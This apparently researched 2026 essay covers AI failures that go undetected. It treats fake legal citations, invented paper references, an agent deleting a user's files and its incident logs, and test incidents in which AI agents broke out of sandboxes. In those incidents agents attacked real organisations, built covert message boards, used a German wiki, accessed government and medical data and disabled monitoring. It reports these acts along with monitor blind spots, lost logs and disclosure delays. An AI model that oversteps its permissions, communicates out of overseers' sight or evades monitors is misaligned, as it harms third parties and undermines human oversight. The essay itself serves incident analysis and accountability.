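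Courts check filings differently, because an opposing lawyer is paid to find fault with them and a judge has to read them. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

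Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, started this database in 2025 because he could find little data on how common such cases were. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) appeared. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore counts errors that somebody caught and a judge wrote about. It probably leaves out false citations that lawyers quietly withdraw before any ruling.

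New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that the main reason is better AI models and tools, and that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

An experiment at Princeton suggests that progress hasn't been so smooth. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight successive default versions of ChatGPT write legal documents from 92 prompts and checked every citation. About 25% of citations from early versions were false. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best version, from mid-2024, but had risen to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The experiment didn't include any model from 2026, so Charlotin could still be right about the recent fall.

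The fall could also be due to errors becoming harder to spot. The Princeton team counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name and reference did not match. Anyone with a legal database can check that in a minute, but checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in court cases, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. If courts catch invented cases more easily than misdescriptions, the true proportion of misdescriptions is higher than 26%.

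Some failures get past a citation check. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a document that a Washington state judge believed a chatbot had written. It cited the law accurately and explained it correctly, but none of it was relevant to the case. The mismatch came to light only because the judge's job was to read the whole document.

That kind of reading is getting harder to keep up. The same judge used to see one or two motions from a person without a lawyer, who can now file ten in 20 minutes. Opposing lawyers miss errors too. Currier (2026) quotes a June 2026 ABA Journal report that courts had admonished lawyers for failing to point out fake citations in their opponents' filings. Software can help. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested found 84.4% of the errors they had planted, but only about four in ten of its warnings can have been right.

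Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that legal AI can produce arguments that quietly hurt the client. If an AI tool leaves out a client's best argument, the opposing lawyer benefits and has no reason to report the error. The adversarial system is therefore good at catching errors that would mislead the court in the filer's favour, but not errors that harm the filer.

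This could matter most for people without lawyers, who have nobody on their own side to check for errors. They account for 60% of the American cases in LawDistrict's analysis and 64% of the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026). Lee warns that his figures don't establish which groups make more errors. His figures also can't include people who lost because of bad AI advice that nobody noticed.

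Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician reviews each draft before sending it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025 and reports that, in real-world pilots, clinicians almost always had to edit them. The edits show that clinicians were reading the drafts, but not how many errors they missed. Some edits may only have shortened the drafts, which tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies.

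### References that nobody looked up

Nobody at a journal has the same incentive to look up every reference as opposing counsel has with a court filing. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories, including arXiv and PubMed Central. The audit conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone, and found that preprint moderation and journals catch only a fraction of them. Charlotin's database of court cases gained a few hundred cases a quarter. These totals don't show which field makes more errors, because a court case can contain several false citations and the world produces far more references than court filings. But they do show how many invented references can accumulate where readers rarely look them up.

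A second audit produced a far lower figure. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), the team found 1,135 suspect references in 619 papers. Two experts examined a random sample of 400 suspect references and confirmed 85.8% as fictitious. The suspect references are about one in 19,000 of those checked, whereas Yin's estimate for 2025 works out at more than one in 1,000 of all the references in Yin's audit. Part of the gap may arise because Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI, the standard digital identifier for publications, which an invented reference may well lack.

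Even so, suspect references became more common in Topaz's data, appearing in 6.3 of every 10,000 papers in 2023, 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in the first quarter of 2026. The newest models were improving over the same period. *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*, describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which new models almost never cited sources that don't exist. In the same article, Topaz attributes the rise to more people using language models, including older ones.

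Neither audit can prove that AI invented a particular reference. People made citation errors long before ChatGPT, and authors seldom disclose that they used AI. Fortune (2026) reports that an American medical journal detected AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, while only 9% of researchers disclosed it when asked before submission. The rise since 2023 makes AI the likely cause of many invented references, but most individual cases could not be attributed to AI even after someone noticed them.

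References are also among the easiest parts of a paper to check, since a computer can look up whether a title exists. If an AI tool had summarised a real study wrongly and the author had pasted the summary in, the reference would still have passed both audits.

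## Agent actions that nobody recorded or reviewed

Someone who gives an agent a task may see only the result, not the hundreds of commands the agent may have run. If one of those commands did damage, it goes undetected unless somebody notices the damage or finds the command in the log.

### A deleted folder and a missing backup

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. A day later the most capable of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, wiped the home directory of Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup. A home directory holds a user's documents and settings. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) quotes him as writing on X that the model had "just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". On 13 July a developer, Bruno Lemos, reported that Sol had deleted his live database. According to HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai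 șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, Lemos had defended the model to his colleagues a few hours earlier and blamed Shumer for giving it too much access.

The Indian Express cautioned that nobody had yet proved the model was at fault. But there was some reason to suspect it, because OpenAI had reported before these complaints that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did so. On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports". In most of them, he said, the user had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can touch. The agent tried to change HOME, the variable that tells programs where the home directory is, to a temporary folder,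 then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

OpenAI promised clearer guidance on permissions and technical safeguards against such deletions, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. The AI Incident Database lists Shumer's case as *Incident 1671*, and the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* also classifies the deletions as an incident. The failure was sudden, and its victims knew at once what they had lost. Shumer noticed the agent deleting files and stopped it.

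Suppose a small company asks an agent to free up space on its accounting server. The agent does so by switching off the nightly backup, and everyone is pleased with the result. Five months later a disk fails, and the owner discovers that her latest backup is five months old. She may well blame the technician who last worked on the server. If the disk doesn't fail, she may never learn that the backups stopped.

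### Four ways to lose the evidence

A log could show what happened to the backup, but sometimes no log exists. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers agreements under which they store no data by default. Otherwise, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under the 30-day rule, the log of the agent switching off the backup would have expired about four months before the disk failed. A short retention period is enough for failures that people discover immediately, like Shumer's, but it erases the evidence of failures they discover months later.

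Users can also lose a log by accident. Codex keeps a diagnostic log inside the home directory, so an agent that deletes the directory may delete the log too. Windows Report's *OpenAI Codex CLI Bug May Wear Out SSDs With Excessive Logging* describes how users worried about wear on their drives could redirect this log to the computer's working memory, where it is permanently lost when the machine shuts down. Other records, such as the server's own, may still show which setting changed and when, but probably not why the agent changed it.

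In other cases a log exists but lacks information that investigators need. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots. The screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session. Investigators then need another source that has this information, such as the website or the user. Logs can also contain false entries. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts examined in that case were spoofed.

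A complete log doesn't help if nobody reads it. In an alert republished by Mondaq, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes logs that nobody queries as "archaeology". Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Unread logs are the easiest of the four problems to fix, because someone can still read them for as long as the company keeps them, though the damage may be harder to undo.

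Finally, a reviewer may misjudge the record. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. A model that can cheat at these tasks may learn to cheat elsewhere. Human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. A second review can correct such a mistake if the record survives, but somebody first needs a reason to doubt the original verdict. People may be less likely to review a record that a colleague has already cleared than one that nobody has checked.

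### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need more than a description of the damage. They divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups: how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which the agent was working, and "cognitive errors", such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding a request. They use the last term for flaws in the agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

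To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The table applies this list to the imaginary missing backup. The last column is an inference from Ezell and colleagues' account of who has access to what, because they did not survey what companies keep.

| Information | What it includes | What it could reveal about the backup | Who probably has it |
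|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its commands and their times | Whether the agent recognised that it was switching off a backup | The developer or the company running the agent, until the logs expire |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, a history of changes and a way to run the same model again | Whether a recent update had made such actions more likely | The developer, while customers see only what it publishes |
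| Tool information | The tools and their versions, permissions, errors, and the state of each tool before and after | Whether the agent had rights it didn't need | Partly the customer, who granted the permissions |

Public information may not explain a security flaw in an AI assistant, even after the flaw has been reported and fixed. Researchers reported one such flaw, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' emails. Attackers could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These explanations call for different remedies. To choose between them, investigators would need the email,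 the model's written reasoning and Microsoft's documentation of its defences, none of which the public incident databases systematically collect.

A company that deploys an agent probably knows what it asked the agent to do and which accounts the agent can use, but it may not know how the developer recently changed the model. It may also be unable to identify the agent's actions in its own records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their logs would let them distinguish an AI-caused incident from routine automated traffic.

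Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an agent does something risky, such as spending a user's money, even if nobody has reported a problem. They acknowledge that storage is expensive and that logs can contain private information. Keeping logs longer only for risky tasks limits both problems, but someone has to recognise the risk in advance. The owner of the accounting server may not have thought of freeing up space as risky.

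### Anthropic's review of its own logs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to go back through the logs it had kept. It did so that same month, to check whether its own Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

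The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, they had identified six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

All six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercises came from an outside company, Irregular. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Four of the runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents:

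- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

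On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within about an hour, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anybody connected it with an AI until the company read its own transcripts.

The evidence was clear once someone read the transcripts. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that the target was real, and Anthropic later confirmed that the models had not tried to hide what they were doing. Each run contained between 10 and 34 hours of activity. But a random check of 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of these six. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the transcripts might have gone unread for much longer.

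The review relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. The incident had gone undetected for about seven months, and it brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

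Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but much less so about errors like the missing backup, since an agent can switch off a backup without connecting to the internet.

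### Reading the same transcripts twice

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, arguing that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task, and Anthropic now described both as forms of misalignment.

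Researchers got some of the new evidence by re-running the models from particular points in the transcripts. When they edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model also looked less cautious than it had in July, when its decision to stop was one of the more encouraging findings. When the researchers re-ran it from that same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

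The September account also discloses that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned. This is a real example of an error that initially went unreported, and the evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts.

AI reviewers can misread logs too. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Investigators have good cause to keep a model's reasoning, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, but they should also judge the model's actions without it.

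Nearly all of this rests on Anthropic's own account. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's 5 November report about Anthropic was a separate study of how the company uses AI in its research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### One run in 23,500

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Adding the January run would not give a reliable rate, because Anthropic has not said how many runs the first search overlooked. Four of the six were Opus 4.7 runs of the same exercise, so counting them as one incident lowers the rate to about one in 47,000.

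The choice of denominator affects the rate even more. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have had internet access, and some may have had no live connection. If only a tenth had one, the rate among those would be about one in 2,350. Seven runs among 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts came from tasks that gave the model no reason to attack anyone.

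None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because customers rarely tell an agent to break into a computer while wrongly telling it that it has no internet access. The models were also running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic tested those safeguards on the first three incidents and found that they would have stopped all three. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

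In another of its experiments, researchers gave the models simulated coding and data-engineering tasks designed to be impossible without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. The researchers don't know how often customers unintentionally set tasks like these, but the results show that a model may overstep its limits without anyone asking it to attack something.

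The rate of one in 23,500 could be far too low for small errors, because the review was a search for internet access and break-ins at real organisations. A run in which Claude damaged a file inside a properly sealed test environment would not have counted towards the six.

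## Failures inside AI companies and how they came out in 2026

The runs in Anthropic's review were tests, and test failures seldom become public the way product failures do. When a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows which product did it and can complain on social media. A model in training, testing or internal deployment has no customers. If it damages something inside the company, only employees see the damage, and they are usually bound by confidentiality. If it damages something outside, the victims may notice an intrusion but are unlikely to discover that it came from a test at an AI company.

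The model may also be secret. Outside researchers can try to reproduce misbehavior in a released model, but not in a prototype that only its developer can run.

Some failures are probably more common in tests than in public use, because developers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how readily its models would break into the infrastructure around them during a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this behaviour could be more than 100 times rarer when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. If other companies' tests are similar, this kind of failure is most likely in internal tests, which outsiders see less of than public use.

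Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had described the problem more than a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It argued that companies would use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that this use appeared to have no real governance. It warned that a misaligned system might escape human control while working on the company's AI research, or that a company might gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. Its recommendations included extending companies' safety policies to internal use and sharing some information about that use. The scenarios it described were hypothetical and far graver than anything that came out in 2026, but that year's cases show how long outsiders can remain unaware of what happens inside an AI company.

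### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

On 12 May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a file it could not reach. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agent left a note in an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, so the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

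A month later, on 27 June, a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which models must find and exploit security flaws. They also saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

California's attorney general later sued OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI made this decision believing the activity was part of the evaluation. That would be an easy mistake, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, and an alert that would cause alarm elsewhere in the company can look like a sign that the test is working.

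The agents continued until their traffic brought the package service down on 4 July. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's developer about a flaw. As a side effect, rebuilding the service wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

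Some OpenAI employees had therefore known about the message board for more than a month, while the people who most needed to know did not. News of a failure can fail to reach the right people inside a company for the same reasons it fails to reach the public. The person who sees the failure may not think it important, or may not tell anyone who can act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

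OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. The company believes that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the claim may overstate how well they would have worked in July. The alert would also have needed a different response from the one on 27 June.

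### Two companies investigate the same attack

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) later said that Hugging Face had caught an AI agent in its systems, but that OpenAI had not yet told Hugging Face whose agent it was.

OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. At first, nobody connected this with the attack on Hugging Face.

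The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

For four days, the attack was public but nobody had attributed it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection because the agents later attacked its own systems, in activity separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Hugging Face could still have traced the attack from the address in its records, but a smaller victim with less security expertise might never have managed it.

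The first disclosure was fast but did not mention the message board, the sighting in May or the alert on 27 June. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. An update on 28 July added that OpenAI was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. The May events became public in August, first in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and then in the technical report of 26 August.

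### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They took no payment from the company but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for their analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and roughly 1,200 had used the main message board during it.

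On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The investigators later concluded that the models had quickly worked out how to generate the required answers themselves, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A company or regulator that relied on the first explanation might have focused on hiding the answers better, which would not have removed this motive.

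However, OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events in May, OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. The public account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and California's complaint, not from an independent investigation.

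The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. They had to request data, and OpenAI at first provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out this limitation, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. By the investigators' estimate, this covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They revised their report substantially because of the extra data, so the two-day visit first planned would have produced a less reliable account.

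Even 1,300 transcripts were too many to read, since most were extremely long. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they overlooked for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

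OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their findings, but the admission shows how much an investigator may depend on a company's goodwill.

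The raw evidence was still not public. On 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had not released the logs he had asked for, and called its reply to his earlier questions "insufficient" (Casar, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. This is wider access than METR had in August, but according to Inc. Russia (2026), Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material on grounds of security or intellectual property.

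### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack. In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board from May to July, leaving thousands of posts. The wiki was public, but the activity came to light only when outside researchers reconstructed it and published their findings on 4 September.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had known about its agents' posts on the wiki for weeks without disclosing them. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, so it disclosed the attack the day after it made the connection. But it regarded the wiki posts as another instance of a kind of misalignment it had already described in its research and in the GPT-5.6 safety notes.

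This distinction makes some sense. An intruder in a company's servers can steal passwords and customer data, so the victim needs to know at once. Unwanted posts on a wiki are mostly a nuisance to the people who run it. But the wiki was arguably better evidence of the agents' behaviour, because it showed that their unauthorised communication extended beyond one internal service or one hacking test. OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a security incident. It has since created its own disclosure framework.

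The publication led the US senator Richard Blumenthal to write to Altman on 9 September about what he called a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had previously disclosed. Blumenthal (2026) was also troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

### One faulty test at four companies

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. This became public on 18 September, when Bloomberg reported it and Google confirmed it. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the tests came from Irregular, the outside company whose misconfigured exercises had also let Claude attack real organisations. Irregular confirmed that breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of the same problem. It had told the affected developers in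 late July, and the four companies then disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks.

Each discovery seems to have led to the next. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, OpenAI recognised its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its logs. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, around the time Irregular alerted the other companies. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion in July, Google might not have learned about its own break-ins until much later.

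Because the disclosures came separately, they looked like independent failures. Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment indicates a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four companies independently losing control of their models would tell us about what the models can do. The common cause makes the four cases weaker evidence than four unrelated ones, but it doesn't settle how the models behaved. Anthropic eventually concluded that its models had been at fault as well as the test.

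### Medical and government data

OpenAI's agents also accessed data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The blogger Zvi, who has followed the disclosures closely, lists this among the cases public by late September. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state's lawsuit alleges agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The suit also mentions Australian government websites, so it probably refers to the same case.

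On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Zvi, agents had used login credentials they found online to take data from the Census Bureau, tried and failed to break into the Education Department's website, and reposted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum.

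The newspaper reported that OpenAI did not know about these events at the time. Researchers at Transluce provided the account of the Education Department case while OpenAI was still investigating it, so outsiders had worked out at least some of what the agents did before OpenAI could confirm it.

OpenAI's explanation is that its models often turn to governments and universities when they need authoritative public information. If so, a research question whose answer was behind a login page might be enough to lead an agent to try to get past access controls, even outside a hacking test.

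### How long disclosure took

The table compares these cases with the first three that Anthropic found in its logs. A dash marks an uncertain date or source.

| Failure | When it happened | When staff knew | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI | From 12 May | About 26 May | August | OpenAI |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June, extent on 5 July | August | OpenAI |
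| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July as an attack, 21 July as OpenAI's | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Break-ins by Claude | From April | 23 to 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Posts on the German wiki | May to July | Weeks before publication | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Break-ins by Gemini | May | Late July | 18 September | Bloomberg, confirmed by Google |
| Access to Australian Medicare data | — | — | By late September | — |
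| Contact with US government websites | Summer | — | 25 September | OpenAI and the *New York Times* |
| Escape from an OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI |

The time before the public learns of a failure includes the company's delay in noticing it and its delay in disclosing it. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest break-ins, which happened in April, then about a week to publish them. OpenAI staff noticed the first message board within two weeks, but the public didn't learn of it for at least two more months. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay in noticing, but not the delay in disclosure.

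OpenAI disclosed the September escape within five days, much faster than it disclosed the May events. By then it had a disclosure framework, and senators and journalists were asking questions. It also announced that it was pausing some of its work because of the escape, and the pause would have been hard to explain without mentioning the escape. One fast disclosure under those conditions is weak evidence that the company will be as quick without outside scrutiny.

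In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company rated two of the incidents "critical", but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Five days later, Rao (2026) reported another OpenAI case in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*.

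The table makes disclosure look faster than it is because it includes only failures that became public. A failure from May that is still secret has already stayed hidden longer than most of those listed, but nobody outside the company can add it. A list made a month earlier would have lacked the October cases for the same reason.

### Six reports or tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, news reports variously put the number of incidents at six, about two dozen, dozens, and tens of thousands. These figures do not necessarily conflict, since they are counts of different things.

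The smallest number was the count of cases that OpenAI had written up. On 17 September, Forlini (2026) reported the first six under the company's new framework in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The count covers only cases published under that framework, so it leaves out earlier disclosures such as the Hugging Face incident.

The count of roughly two dozen incidents depends on what counts as a single incident. Anthropic counted the six break-ins from its first review as three incidents, and Irregular described the breaches at four companies as one issue. Counting victims would give a higher number than either company's.

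In its late-September update, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third-party organisations. It had started with those whose security controls its models might have bypassed, those whose services the models might have disrupted and those otherwise harmed by misaligned behaviour. It was still notifying others, so the number was bound to rise. But it included some organisations whose defences the models might not have bypassed, so it was not a count of confirmed break-ins. OpenAI let each organisation decide whether to make its case public, which is one reason most remained anonymous.

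The largest figure came from Axios, which reported on 26 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents between them. Zvi describes these as potential incidents, and the count could shrink sharply on review. Anthropic's widest search of its own transcripts flagged millions for review but found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

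They could also include many real but minor failures. One of the US government cases was the reposting of data that was already public, which Zvi dismisses as nothing. It was still a failure, but a company looking only for serious break-ins would discard it. The final number therefore depends on how serious a case has to be and how many suspicions prove correct. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told reporters that what researchers had seen so far was "just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but that is only his judgment about the unseen cases.

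The attack on Hugging Face produces very different counts depending on what is counted, even though nobody disputes the facts. It was one incident, but it involved Hugging Face and accounts on four other services, so it affected at least five organisations. About 700 agents took part, and California's complaint attributes 17,600 actions to them. Comparing companies or months requires knowing whether a figure counts incidents, organisations, agents or actions.

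According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* before the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Without shared rules for what to log, though, each company would still count incidents in its own way.

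### The 80 cases in California's lawsuit

The most useful count emerged in November from a state investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, formally demanded information from OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had admitted to his office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing".

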